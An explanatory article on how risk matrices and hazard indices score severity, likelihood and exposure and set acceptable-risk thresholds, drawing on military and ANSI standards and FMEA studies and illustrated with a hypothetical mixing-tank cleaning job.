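# Risk matrices and hazard indices: how acceptable-risk thresholds are set and whether they transfer to AI systems

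## Hazards, risk and the standards that ask for scoring

A risk matrix is a table that safety engineers use to judge dangerous work. They rate how badly a task could hurt someone and how probable that injury is, then use the table to convert the two ratings into a level of risk. A hazard index expresses risk as a number instead. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, an organisation compares the result with a limit. It may run risks below the limit but must reduce those above it. Military engineers and machine builders have worked this way for decades. Developers of advanced AI systems face a similar decision when they consider releasing a model, though they know far less about how often their product fails.

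At a hypothetical plant, a technician climbs into a mixing tank once a week and spends half an hour cleaning it. The tank has an agitator, a set of motor-driven blades, and the last batch has left solvent on the walls. The plant manager has to decide whether to let the job continue unchanged.

### The terms, applied to the tank

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. The tank has at least two that could kill: the blades, if the motor starts, and the solvent vapour. Standards define the word differently. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) counts fuel in the wrong place as a hazard, but not the fuel itself. By that reasoning, vapour around the technician's head is a hazard but solvent in a sealed drum is not. ANSI Z10, the American standard for managing workplace safety, has a wider definition. In *Advanced Safety Management*, the safety consultant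 Fred Manuele (2014) quotes it as covering any condition, set of circumstances or "inherent property" that can injure, so a toxic solvent is a hazard wherever it is. The definition affects which hazards are listed, and only listed hazards are scored.

*Exposure* is how many people meet the hazard, how often and for how long. Here, one person is exposed for half an hour a week, or about 25 hours over a 50-week year. Z10's definition also includes intensity, so thick vapour means more exposure than thin vapour over the same half hour.

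*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened. For both the blades and the vapour, the answer is death.

*Likelihood* is how probable the harm is over a stated period, number of uses or lifetime. Manuele (2008), in *Prevention Through Design*, insists on stating the interval. Suppose, for illustration, that the agitator starts with the technician inside on one entry in 10,000. With weekly cleaning, or about 50 entries a year, the chance is about 1 in 200 over one year and about 1 in 20 over ten. A manager who hears only the per-entry figure may well make a different decision about the same tank than one who hears the ten-year figure.

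The likelihood rating also depends on which event it refers to. In the 1977 military text, it is the likelihood that "a hazard will occur", and in Z10 it is the likelihood of an incident or exposure that *could* result in harm. Neither is quite the chance that the technician dies, because an agitator might start by accident while the tank is empty. An engineer who pairs the severity "death" with the likelihood of any accidental start will overstate the risk, so both ratings have to describe the same outcome.

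*Risk* is an estimate of both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. If nobody enters the tank, the blades are just as sharp, but the risk to the technician disappears.

*Residual risk* is what remains after protective measures. The crew can lock off the motor, blow fresh air through the tank and test the air before anyone goes in, but someone may still lock the wrong switch. Manuele says in his 2008 article that some residual risk remains for as long as the work continues, whatever the precautions.

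*Acceptable risk* is risk that a stated rule allows an organisation to run without reducing it further. Manuele's definition in that article requires the risk to be both as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP, roughly the point where further reduction would cost too much for what it gains) and tolerable in the setting. The manager is therefore asking whether the tank's residual risk is acceptable.

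Complying with existing safety rules does not settle that question. Manuele's example is lockout, the practice of locking a machine's power off before working on it. A plant can meet the electrical code, the federal workplace rules and the lockout standard and still put the lockout point 200 feet away on the floor above, where people are tempted to skip it. He reports that investigators of electrocutions often find that an inconvenient lockout point was one of the causes. A technician at the tank could face this layout in a plant that passes every inspection.

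### From missile programmes to machine tools

McAllister and Turner, in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, trace this way of scoring hazards from a 1962 document for ballistic missiles, through a 1966 specification for aircraft, space and electronic systems, to the military standard MIL-STD-882 in July 1969. The US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), drawing on a history by Clifton Ericson, describes the 1969 text as the Defense Department's first system safety standard and says it made a safety programme mandatory for everything the department bought.

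Manuele calls MIL-STD-882 the "grandfather" of risk assessment matrices, which is fair for the family of standards, although the matrix first appeared in the third edition, MIL-STD-882B of March 1984. According to McAllister and Turner, the original 1969 edition defined levels of hazard but contained no matrix. The second edition, MIL-STD-882A of June 1977, also had no matrix, but it added probability. It has four categories of severity, from "catastrophic" to "negligible", and an example scale of six levels of probability, from "frequent" to "impossible". As an example of risk assessment, it describes giving each category a number, combining the numbers and ranking the hazards by the result. This is effectively a hazard index, so in this line of standards the index came before the matrix.

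But the Department of Defense did not want both ratings at every stage. According to the 1977 text, severity alone is generally enough in early design, because the priority then is to design hazards out. Probability is then rated for the hazards that remain. Under this approach, a designer sketching the mixing tank would see that the hazard could kill someone and look for a way to clean the tank from outside, without first asking how often the motor might start.

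The military editions also specify who decides what risk is acceptable. The purpose of the 1984 edition, as quoted in the abstract of *Systems safety including DOD standards*, was to reduce risk "to a level acceptable to the managing activity", meaning the office in charge of the programme. The February 2000 edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety*, requires the residual risk to be reported to the appropriate authority, which must accept that risk.

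By the 2000s risk assessment had spread well beyond the armed forces. Manuele lists American standards and guidelines for packaging machinery, industrial robots, machine tools and semiconductor equipment, and international machine safety standards that manufacturers had to certify they met before selling equipment in the European Union. He reprints a matrix from a 2000 technical report on machine tools, which has four levels of likelihood where his adaptation of the military matrix has five. He says such matrices descend from MIL-STD-882 but does not trace the descent document by document, though the resemblance is plain. He also notes that definitions of severity, probability and risk level differ greatly from one matrix to the next, and advises each organisation to draw up its own.

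### What ANSI Z10 requires

ANSI Z10 covers how an employer manages workplace safety as a whole, whereas machine standards cover a type of equipment. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves voluntary standards in the United States, approved it on 25 July 2005. According to Manuele's *Advanced Safety Management* (2008), it was the first US national consensus standard for occupational health and safety management systems in organisations of every size and type. The committee's chair, Alan Leibowitz, recalls in the book's foreword that the first meeting opened with an argument over whether there should be such a standard. Opponents feared severe consequences if the committee got it wrong.

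The committee revised Z10 in 2012, and it was reaffirmed in 2017. ANSI approved a third edition in 2019, according to O'Reilly's *An Overview of ANSI/ASSP Z10.0-2019 and ANSI/ASSP/ISO 45001-2018*. AIHA's *Revised Z10 Management Systems Standard Now Available* (2019) explains that the third edition has the ten-section structure of ISO 45001, the 2018 international standard on the same subject. The third edition appears to be the latest, since ANSI's online store sells it in a package with a 2026 edition of another standard, ISO 14001.

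Manuele's 2014 book quotes the 2012 edition at length. The edition uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice. Four of the requirements are relevant to the tank.

Clause 4.2 requires the organisation to assess the level of risk for the hazards it has identified and set priorities. Those priorities can also take account of feasibility, regulations and business consequences, and an explanatory note includes sales, profit and public image among the business consequences. Clause 5.1.1, added in 2012, calls for a risk assessment process "appropriate to the nature of hazards and level of risk".

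Clause 5.1.2 is much more specific. It lists six kinds of control in order of preference, and the organisation has to work down from the top. For the tank, the order might be as follows.

| Control, in Z10's order | Possible measure on the tank |
|---|---|
| Elimination | Spray nozzles that wash the tank from inside, so that nobody enters |
| Substitution | A water-based product in place of the solvent |
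| Engineering controls | A disconnect switch beside the hatch; forced ventilation |
| Warnings | A gas alarm |
| Administrative controls | An entry permit; a second worker on watch at the hatch |
| Personal protective equipment | A mask with its own air supply |

The ranking puts first the measures that depend least on people behaving well. For example, a ventilation fan that runs whenever the hatch is open works even if a technician forgets to wear a mask. But the clause calls for *feasible* risk reduction and lists cost-effectiveness and available technology among the factors to consider, so a manager may decide against the nozzles because of their price. According to an explanatory note, the organisation then adds lower-ranked controls where the higher-ranked ones do not bring the risk to an acceptable level.

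Clause 6.4, on corrective action, also uses that phrase. The organisation must deal with hazards that it is not controlling "to an acceptable level of risk", and must act faster on high-risk ones. Manuele considers this a major change because the 2005 edition did not expressly require organisations to reach acceptable risk levels. The clause describes high-risk hazards as those that could cause death or serious injury or illness, without mentioning likelihood, so both hazards in the tank would qualify no matter how rarely the motor starts.

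### What Z10 leaves to the user

Manuele points out that Z10's list of definitions does not include acceptable risk, even though the goal of reaching it appears throughout the text. The four clauses also leave the organisation to choose how many categories of severity and likelihood to use, how to combine them, and at what level to stop work.

The committee left these gaps deliberately. Z10 is a management system standard, so it sets out the processes an organisation must have but not their content. In Manuele's example, Z10 requires employers to make sure that workers are competent, whereas a specification standard might require at least 12 hours of initial training for engineers and six more every year. Leibowitz concedes in his foreword that some readers will find Z10 lacking, because the format does not allow detailed direction on how to apply it.

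Appendix F of the 2012 edition, a six-page overview of risk assessment, includes an example matrix, but Manuele notes that the appendices are not part of the standard, so the matrix is not binding. He also tells safety professionals to develop a matrix that suits the organisation they advise. The scope statement of the 2019 edition, ANSI/ASSP's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2019), still offers "flexibility in how to conform", in proportion to each organisation's risks.

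Two plants with identical tanks could therefore both conform to Z10 and give their technicians opposite answers. One might use a matrix that rates a remote chance of death as a medium risk, and let the work continue while it plans improvements. The other might forbid any entry that could kill until it has fitted the nozzles. Conformity is voluntary, but Manuele warns consultants that an injured worker's lawyer could present Z10 in court as the state of the art. Even then, Z10 requires the plant to assess the tank but gives no figure for how much risk the technician may run.

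### The name "relative hazard index"

Some organisations want a numerical rating, while others accept a word such as "medium". Such a number is sometimes called a "relative hazard index", but that term is not among the definitions Manuele quotes from the 2005 and 2012 editions of Z10.

A very similar name belongs to a different calculation. Kenoyer, Stenner and colleagues (2000), in *Estimating Worker Risk Levels Using Accident/Incident Data*, work from injury records. They wrote the report at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, which faced decades of cleanup at its former nuclear weapons sites. They begin with a "relative physical hazard level", an injury rate weighted by seriousness:

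level = 100 × (1,000,000 D + 500,000 T + 2,000 L + 1,000 A + 400 R + 2,000 N) ÷ hours worked

D is the number of deaths, T the number of permanent transfers or terminations because of injury or illness, and L the number of cases with lost workdays. A is the number of days away from work, R the number of days of restricted work, and N the number of other non-fatal cases. One death has the same weight as 500 of these other cases. In the first quarter of 1997, the example programme recorded 207,412 hours of work, one lost-workday case, 12 days of restricted work and three other non-fatal cases. This gives a weighted sum of 12,800 and a level of 6.17.

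The "Relative Physical Hazard Index" is this level multiplied by the hours that managers expect people to work in a future year, divided by 100. With the level held at 8.1, the index is 64,800 for 1999 and 25,499 for 2015. The fall comes entirely from a smaller projected workforce. The index forecasts the burden of injury across a programme and does not measure whether a particular task is dangerous.

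Accident records of this kind would not help much with the tank either. In the four quarters of 1998, the level for the example programme varied between zero and 17.97, on roughly 200,000 hours of work a quarter. Kenoyer and colleagues attribute such swings to the small number of cases, since no quarter in their two years of data had more than six recordable ones. The technician spends about 25 hours a year in the tank, so this work will probably never produce a record from which anyone could calculate a rate.

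Engineers therefore score such tasks by judgement, and the number they compute is called a *hazard index*. They compute it from scores for severity and likelihood, and sometimes exposure. Manuele describes two-factor assessment as the usual practice for many years and notes that some later systems have three or four factors. Engineers use the number to rank the tank job against the other jobs in the plant.

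## How a task's severity, exposure and likelihood are scored

Before rating the tank job, the assessor has to decide what it includes, which is the first step in the procedure Manuele sets out in his 2008 article. The assessor chooses a task small enough to handle, fixes where it begins and ends, and states the phase of operation, because cleaning a machine exposes people to different hazards from running it. The assessor also decides whether to count only injury to workers or the public, or to include damage to property, the environment and the business. For the tank, suppose the job begins when the crew opens the hatch and ends when the crew closes it, and the manager counts only harm to people. Draining the last batch is then a separate task with its own score.

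The assessor then lists the hazards, using accident records, manufacturers' literature, checklists and interviews with workers. For each hazard, the assessor looks for *failure modes*, the ways something could go wrong and let the hazard reach someone. The agitator could start because a colleague in the control room presses the button, a timer begins the mixing cycle, or the technician has locked off the wrong motor. Manuele has assessors ask what controls are in place, how well they work and how easily people can defeat them. The answers change the score, so a score means little without a note of the controls it is based on. One company's process, which Manuele reproduces, scores each hazard before and after the new controls. The tank scores below are for the job as the crew does it today.

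The assessor next estimates exposure. For the tank, one technician enters it 50 times a year, for about 25 hours in total. Manuele warns that estimating exposure takes more judgement than one might expect. For instance, the assessor has to decide whether to count a second worker who leans through the hatch to pass in a hose.

### Severity: the worst credible outcome

Manuele tells assessors to identify the worst *credible* consequence of a hazard, not the worst *conceivable* one, because almost any hazard could kill a great many people with enough bad luck. A spark might ignite the solvent vapour, for example, and the fire might spread through the plant and into the town. If assessors scored outcomes like that, they would rate nearly every hazard in the plant "catastrophic" and the severity rating would no longer separate them. The *Risk Assessment Code Matrix* from the National Wildfire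 Coordinating Group (NWCG), which coordinates US wildfire agencies, also defines severity as the worst credible consequence. For both the blades and the vapour, that is the death of the technician.

Assessors have to judge which outcomes are "credible". Manuele recommends historical data as a baseline, with "informed speculations" to fill in the rest. But an assessor who rules out the burning town has already judged it too improbable to count, so the severity score includes part of the likelihood estimate. This is fairly safe for cleaning a mixing tank, because people have done it for a long time. A new process has little history to consult, and an assessor may dismiss an outcome only because it has not happened yet.

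The assessor then matches the outcome to a category. Manuele reprints two severity scales, which describe injuries to people as follows.

| Category | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | One or more fatalities |
| Critical | Disability that is permanent or lasts over 3 months | Disabling injury or illness |
| Marginal | Minor injury, lost-workday accident | Medical treatment or restricted work |
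| Negligible | First aid or minor medical treatment | First aid only |

The technician's death is catastrophic on both scales, but the scales can classify other injuries differently. Complete paralysis would be catastrophic on scale A but only critical on scale B. A broken wrist that kept the technician off work for six weeks would be marginal on scale A and might well be critical on scale B. Both scales put all fatal accidents in one category, so a fire that killed thirty people would score the same as the technician's death.

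Some definitions mix severity with likelihood. In the NWCG matrix, "catastrophic" severity means an "imminent and immediate" danger of death or permanent disability. An assessor might rate the blades below catastrophic because the motor rarely starts, then give them a low likelihood for the same reason, counting the rarity twice. The highest likelihood category, "frequent", also includes severity, since NWCG defines it as an immediate danger to health and safety through continuous exposure.

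The Bureau of Indian Affairs (BIA), a US government agency, uses almost the same scheme but defines the lowest likelihood category, "rarely", differently. NWCG uses it for events that may still occur in rare circumstances, while BIA's *Risk Assessment Code (RAC)* uses it for events that the assessor may assume will not occur.

### Likelihood: how often, over what period

Likelihood is usually the score with the least evidence. Manuele calls the estimate subjective unless there are data on how often the event happens, and he says such data are rare. In his view, many assessments that look quantitative are qualitative, because people have to make so many judgements to arrive at the numbers. He reprints two likelihood scales, one that uses only words and one based on calendar time. The level numbers in this table only rank the levels.

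| Level | Word scale | Calendar scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Frequent: likely to occur repeatedly | Frequent: could occur annually |
| 4 | Probable: likely to occur several times | Likely: could occur once in 2 years |
| 3 | Occasional: likely to occur sometime | Possible: not more than once in 5 years |
| 2 | Remote: not likely to occur | Rare: not more than once in 10 years |
| 1 | Improbable: so unlikely that one can assume it will not happen | Unlikely: not more than once in 20 years |

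Suppose the plant's records show that the ventilation fan cuts out during a clean about once in ten years. On the calendar scale this is level 2, "rare". On the word scale, an assessor thinking about the coming year sees a chance of about 10%, judges the failure "not likely to occur" and also chooses level 2. A colleague thinking about the tank's 40-year life expects four failures, which is "several times", and chooses level 4. Their scores differ because the word scale does not specify a period.

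The calendar scale avoids that problem but doesn't distinguish among very rare events. An event expected once in 200 years gets the same score as one expected once in a million years, which is a serious loss of detail when the outcome is death.

The choice of period affects the tank's score even more. Take the same assumed rate as before, one start with the technician inside per 10,000 entries, and assume also that any such start is fatal and that each entry is independent of the others. If the chance per entry is *p*, the chance of at least one fatal start in *n* entries is

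1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Multiplying *p* by *n* gives nearly the same answer when the result is small, but with enough entries it gives a probability above 100%.

The last column of the next table uses the example limits that NDIA lists from MIL-STD-882C, the fourth edition of the military standard. Under these limits, "frequent" means a probability above 1 in 10, "probable" between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, "occasional" between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, "remote" between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and "improbable" anything lower.

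| Period | Entries | Chance of a fatal start | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 1 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Remote |
| One year | 50 | 0.5% (1 in 200) | Occasional |
| A 40-year working life | 2,000 | 18% (more than 1 in 6) | Frequent |

The lifetime figure is about 1,800 times the figure for one entry, although nothing about the tank has changed. A yearly or lifetime figure already includes how often the technician enters, so a separate exposure score for frequency would count the entries twice.

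Whoever scores the task should also specify whose risk is being scored. The 18% assumes that one person does every clean for 40 years. If four technicians took equal turns, each would face a chance of about 5% over a career, but the chance that the tank kills someone would still be 18%.

The rest of the worked example uses Manuele's word scale and measures likelihood over a working life. The blades score *catastrophic* for severity. An 18% chance counts as "not likely to occur", so they score *remote* for likelihood. The technician might reasonably object to "remote", particularly since the same 18% is "frequent" in the military example.

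### How people read the words

Assessors may also rely on a category's name without checking its definition. Jensen and Hansen (2020), in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns of Risk Assessment*, studied how people interpret such names without definitions. They asked 100 engineering and safety students in Montana to rate 48 words and phrases, 16 each for severity, likelihood and exposure, by marking a point on a line from 0 to 100. They discarded 16 booklets that contained many implausible answers, such as a low rating for "certain", and averaged the ratings from the other 84.

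Jensen and Hansen then looked up the five likelihood names in MIL-STD-882E, whose matrix Z10 reprinted in 2012 as its example. "Frequent" averaged 72.0, "probable" 68.2 and "occasionally" 40.2. "Remote" and "improbable" were less than two points apart, and their order is uncertain because the paper's text gives 19.9 and 18.2, while its table of results gives 16.9 and 18.7. They conclude that the five names convey only three levels, so assessors have to rely on the written descriptions.

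The comparison is rough because the students rated "frequent", "occasionally" and "remote" as terms for exposure and the other two as terms for likelihood. Only 11 of the 84 had served on a risk assessment team. The study may also understate how much readers differ, since 13 of the 16 discarded booklets came from students whose first language was not English, and many workplaces employ non-native speakers. Among the likelihood terms, "almost incredible" had by far the widest spread, and a couple of students asked whether it meant something very good or very bad.

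Climate scientists have tried to solve the problem by giving each term a numerical range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, "unlikely" for those below 33% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel meant. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Double negatives may explain some of this, since three of the six sentences with these two terms contained one, such as an event being unlikely *not* to happen.

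The pattern also appears outside Illinois. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) surveyed people in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses and says that people in every sample read the probability words as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

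The participants were members of the public reading about the climate, and engineers with a scale in front of them may do better. But managers and workers also read risk assessments, and fatal workplace hazards are usually at the low end of the scale, where the Illinois readers did badly. The tank's 0.5% yearly chance would be "exceptionally unlikely" in an IPCC report, which uses that term for anything under 1%, but "occasional" in the military example.

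### Whether assessors agree

Assessors also disagree when they use the same numbered scales. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, which use *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA). A team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, how often it occurs and how easily staff would detect it. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a UK radiotherapy centre, working separately, scored 34 failure modes. For 17 of them, the scores differed by more than five points on at least one of the three scales.

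AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study in which independent groups analysed the same process and did not reach similar conclusions about what might fail or how severe the failures would be.

*Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment* offers a closer comparison with factory work. Observers rated repetitive hand work using six established methods and agreed on the overall risk level between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the method. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement while allowing for chance (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.18 to 0.65. The method with 83% agreement had the lowest kappa, probably because observers put most tasks at the same level and so would often have matched by chance.

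Such clustering may be common. The eight2late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* reports an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were 3s or 4s. The figure is second-hand, but if it is right, two assessors can often give a hazard the same score even though they judge it differently.

### What definitions and discussion achieve

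Practitioners know that these scores are subjective, and they address this mainly by discussing them until the group agrees and by writing definitions for each category. Manuele calls consensus "a highly desirable goal" and recommends consulting experienced people who are close to the work. He recommends seeking consensus even when the answer looks obvious to the safety professional, because people who have agreed on a risk are more willing to act on it. Jensen and Hansen recommend describing every category specifically and defining likelihood over a stated period or number of uses, such as 20 years or 10,000 uses.

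Written definitions help, and they help more when they appear beside the words they define. In the 2009 experiment, Budescu and colleagues let one group consult the IPCC's table of definitions whenever they liked. Only about 14% of that group's ranges for the four main terms fell entirely within the official ones, compared with 6% in a group that never saw the table. When the numbers were printed beside each word in the sentence, 41% of best estimates fell outside the official range, compared with 53% without them. For a risk matrix, this suggests printing "less than 1 in 1,000 a year" in the row heading and not only in an appendix. Budescu also found that about 40% of readings were consistent with ranges that matched how people already use the words, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own ranges.

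Discussion can narrow the differences further. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) describe how nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored possible failures in radiotherapy. The physicists scored alone using the same written guide, then discussed items, particularly those with a standard deviation above three points, and could revise their scores. They also rewrote vague items as concrete scenarios. The scores moved closer together, but the physicists never reached full consensus and continued to differ most over how easily staff would detect a failure. The study had no comparison group, and the list of failures changed along the way, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from discussion.

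Rangel and colleagues attribute part of the remaining disagreement to real differences in equipment and working practices between the hospitals. Of the 63 failures on their final list, eight required action when they averaged the nine physicists' scores and applied a lookup table that gives most weight to severity. That number rose to 38 when they used the highest score any physicist had given on each scale.

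A single consensus score hides that range. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure independently, then discussed their differences with the team until everyone agreed. The team did not formally record those differences, so a manager who sees only the final score cannot tell how far apart the physicists' original scores were.

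A group can also agree on a score that is wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the scores of two English hospital teams with three years of incident reports on the same two antibiotics. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams also gave higher severity scores, which is partly to be expected because they were imagining what could go wrong, while the staff had seen what happened to the patient.

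The comparison rests on only 22 relevant reports, and staff seldom report every error, so the teams' estimates of frequency may be more accurate than it suggests. But both teams left missed doses off their lists, even though these were the most commonly reported failure, with seven of the 22 reports. Better definitions and longer discussions of the scores would not have corrected that omission.

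## How scores become a risk level and a required action

The manager now has a severity rating of *catastrophic* and a likelihood rating of *remote* for the blades. To turn these into a risk level, an assessor can look up the pair in a table, multiply their rank numbers, or calculate an index that includes a further score, such as exposure. These methods give different risk levels for the tank, and its risk is "low" in one published table.

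### Looking up the level in a table

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the edition of the military standard known as MIL-STD-882E, contains this matrix.

| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
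| Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The tank's risk is therefore Serious. Manuele reprints the same 20 cells from the previous edition, MIL-STD-882D. The 2012 edition adds a sixth likelihood level, "eliminated", for hazards that designers have removed. Training, warnings or protective equipment cannot justify assigning this level.

The level in each cell of the table was chosen directly, without arithmetic. Severity was given extra weight, so a catastrophic outcome is always rated at least Medium and a negligible one at most Medium. Programmes must use this matrix unless they obtain formal approval for a tailored version.

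Each likelihood level has one description for a single item and another for a fleet, and the two can lead an assessor to different levels. For one tank, an assessor might accept "remote", which means unlikely but possible in the life of the item. A company with 100 identical tanks, each with the same assumed rate of one fatal start per 10,000 entries, should expect about 20 fatal starts in 40 years. The fleet description that fits best is "will occur several times", which belongs to the "occasional" level, so the risk becomes High.

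Manuele also reprints the matrix for machine tools from ANSI B11.TR3, the technical report of 2000.

| Severity | Very likely | Likely | Unlikely | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Serious | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Low | Negligible |
| Minor | Medium | Low | Negligible | Negligible |

In the machine-tool matrix, a remote chance of death is Low. The result differs partly because "remote" is the lowest of four likelihood levels in this matrix but the second-lowest of five in the military one. The word scale used for the tank defines "remote" as "not likely to occur", which sounds more like the machine-tool level called "unlikely". An assessor who matched the levels by definition rather than by name would get Medium.

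The rest of the difference is a substantive one about how to rate rare deaths. A catastrophic outcome at the lowest likelihood is a Medium risk in the military matrix and a Low risk in the machine-tool matrix. The military category "catastrophic" has to cover the loss of an aircraft and its crew as well as the death of one machine operator, which may explain the stricter rating. A plant that picks one of these tables has therefore decided how to rate rare fatal risks before anyone assesses the tank.

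### Multiplying two ranks

For people who prefer numbers, Manuele gives a 5 × 5 matrix that he compiled from several others. Severity runs from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (catastrophic), and likelihood is rated 1 (unlikely), 2 (seldom), 3 (occasional), 4 (likely) or 5 (frequent). The assessor multiplies the two. A product above 15 is very high risk, 9 to 14 is high, 4 to 8 is moderate and below 4 is low. As printed, the matrix gives no level for a score of exactly 15, such as a catastrophic outcome with occasional likelihood, but the top band was probably meant to start at 15.

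This scale doesn't include the word "remote", so the assessor has to choose an equivalent. "Seldom" and "unlikely" are both fair readings of "not likely to occur", but "seldom" gives 5 × 2 = 10, a high risk, and "unlikely" gives 5 × 1 = 5, a moderate one.

Multiplication also makes severity and likelihood interchangeable. A death that seldom happens (5 × 2) and a negligible injury that happens frequently (2 × 5) both score 10, which is a high risk. The military matrix rates a death of remote likelihood Serious and a frequent negligible injury Medium. The author of a lookup table can change a cell that looks wrong, but a multiplied score is fixed by its two ranks. Those ranks only put categories in order, so a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2, and the products can rank hazards in the wrong order.

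### Adding a score for exposure

Fine (1971), in *Mathematical Evaluations for Controlling Hazards*, wanted a way to decide which hazards to fix first. He worked at the Naval Ordnance Laboratory in Maryland, where inspections produced more hazards than anyone could correct at once. He complained that decisions about expensive repairs often depended on the salesmanship of the safety staff. His formula is

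risk score = consequences × exposure × probability

Consequences are the *most probable* results of an accident, which is a less strict standard than the worst credible outcome. The "hazard-event" is the first undesired event in a chain that could lead to an accident. Exposure is how often the hazard-event occurs, and probability is the chance that the rest of the chain then follows. Each column below is a separate scale.

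| Consequences | Exposure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100: many deaths, or damage over $1 million | 10: continuously, or many times a day | 10: the expected result |
| 50: several deaths, or over $500,000 | 6: about once a day | 6: quite possible, about 50/50 |
| 25: one death, or over $100,000 | 3: weekly to monthly | 3: an unusual coincidence |
| 15: permanent disability, or over $1,000 | 2: monthly to yearly | 1: a remotely possible coincidence |
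| 5: disabling injury, or up to $1,000 | 1: rarely, but it has happened | 0.5: conceivable, but has never happened in many years |
| 1: minor cuts and bruises | 0.5: has never happened, but might | 0.1: practically impossible |

Suppose the hazard-event for the tank is the technician climbing in after locking off the wrong motor. If this happens twice a year and accounts for all the fatal starts, the assumed rate of one fatal start per 10,000 entries means that about one in 400 of these mistakes ends in death. Exposure scores 2 and a death scores 25. If the plant has never had such an accident, probability scores 0.5, and the total is 25 × 2 × 0.5 = 25.

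To interpret such totals, Fine listed about two dozen hazards by score. A window washer leaning out of a third-floor window without a safety belt was at the top with 1,500, and a hammer with a loose head was near the bottom with 18. He then drew two lines across the list by judgement, apparently at about 200 and 90. Work above the upper line should stop until someone reduces the hazard. Hazards between the lines need attention as soon as possible, and those below the lower line need correcting without delay but are not emergencies. The tank is in the lowest group, with the same score as one of Fine's own cases, in which people walked past a building where ovens heated explosives.

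Five years later, at the Naval Weapons Center in California, Kinney and Wiruth adapted the method in *Practical Risk Analysis for Safety Management* (1976). They also multiply three scores, but theirs are for the likelihood of the hazardous event, exposure to it and its possible consequences.

| Likelihood | Exposure | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 10: might well be expected | 10: continuous | 100: many deaths, or damage over $10 million |
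| 6: quite possible | 6: daily | 40: a few deaths, or over $1 million |
| 3: unusual but possible | 3: weekly | 15: one death, or over $100,000 |
| 1: only remotely possible | 2: monthly | 7: serious injury, or over $10,000 |
| 0.5: conceivable but very unlikely | 1: a few times a year | 3: disability, or over $1,000 |
| 0.2: practically impossible | 0.5: yearly | 1: minor first aid, or over $100 |
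| 0.1: virtually impossible | | |

For property, the consequence score is roughly (damage in dollars ÷ 100) to the power 0.4, so ten times the damage gives only about 2.5 times the score. The total score determines which of five verdicts applies.

| Risk score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Over 400 | Very high risk: consider stopping the operation |
| 200 to 400 | High risk: correct immediately |
| 70 to 200 | Substantial risk: correction needed |
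| 20 to 70 | Possible risk: attention indicated |
| Under 20 | Risk perhaps acceptable |

The weekly clean scores 3 for exposure, and the technician's death scores 15 for consequence. The likelihood score is for a single entry, because the exposure score already counts the weekly visits. "Only remotely possible" scores 1, so the product is 45 and the job needs attention. A colleague who chose "unusual but possible" would get 135, which calls for correction. Another who thought the accident "practically impossible" would get 9, which may be acceptable.

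Scores from the two naval indices are not comparable, although the indices look alike. Both reports score a truck that leaves the road and hits a propane tank, but their results differ, mostly because they count different things as exposure. Fine counts how often a truck starts to slide on that road, rates this "rarely", and gets 25 × 1 × 0.5 = 12.5. Kinney and Wiruth count how often traffic passes the tank, rate this "weekly", and get 0.5 × 3 × 25 = 37.5, which they round down to 30.

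A numerical index lets an assessor add the scores of separate hazards. Fine's propane tank was also close to high-pressure air lines that could burst, a hazard that scored 25, and he added the two scores to get 37.5 for the tank as a whole. If the solvent vapour in the mixing tank also scored 25, the cleaning job would score 50. A matrix has no rule for adding Serious risks together, so a job with five Serious hazards can look no worse than a job with one.

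Some systems add a fourth score, such as the number of people exposed. This would not change the overall score while one technician cleans the tank alone, but would raise it if the plant sent in a crew of four.

### Adding a score for detection

The failure modes and effects analysis that hospitals use has detection as its third factor in place of exposure. Manuele reprints a form for it from a 2001 manual by the Automotive Industry Action Group, a car industry body. The team multiplies its three scores to get the *risk priority number*:

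risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each of the three scores runs from 1 to 10, so their product ranges from 1 to 1,000. A high detection score means the checks are poor. Suppose the team scores the wrong-motor mistake 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 7 for detection, because one padlocked switch looks much like another. The product is 140. If the crew starts pressing the agitator's start button before each entry to prove the motor is dead, detection might fall to 2 and the product to 40. The technician would still lock off the wrong motor as often as before, but someone would usually notice in time.

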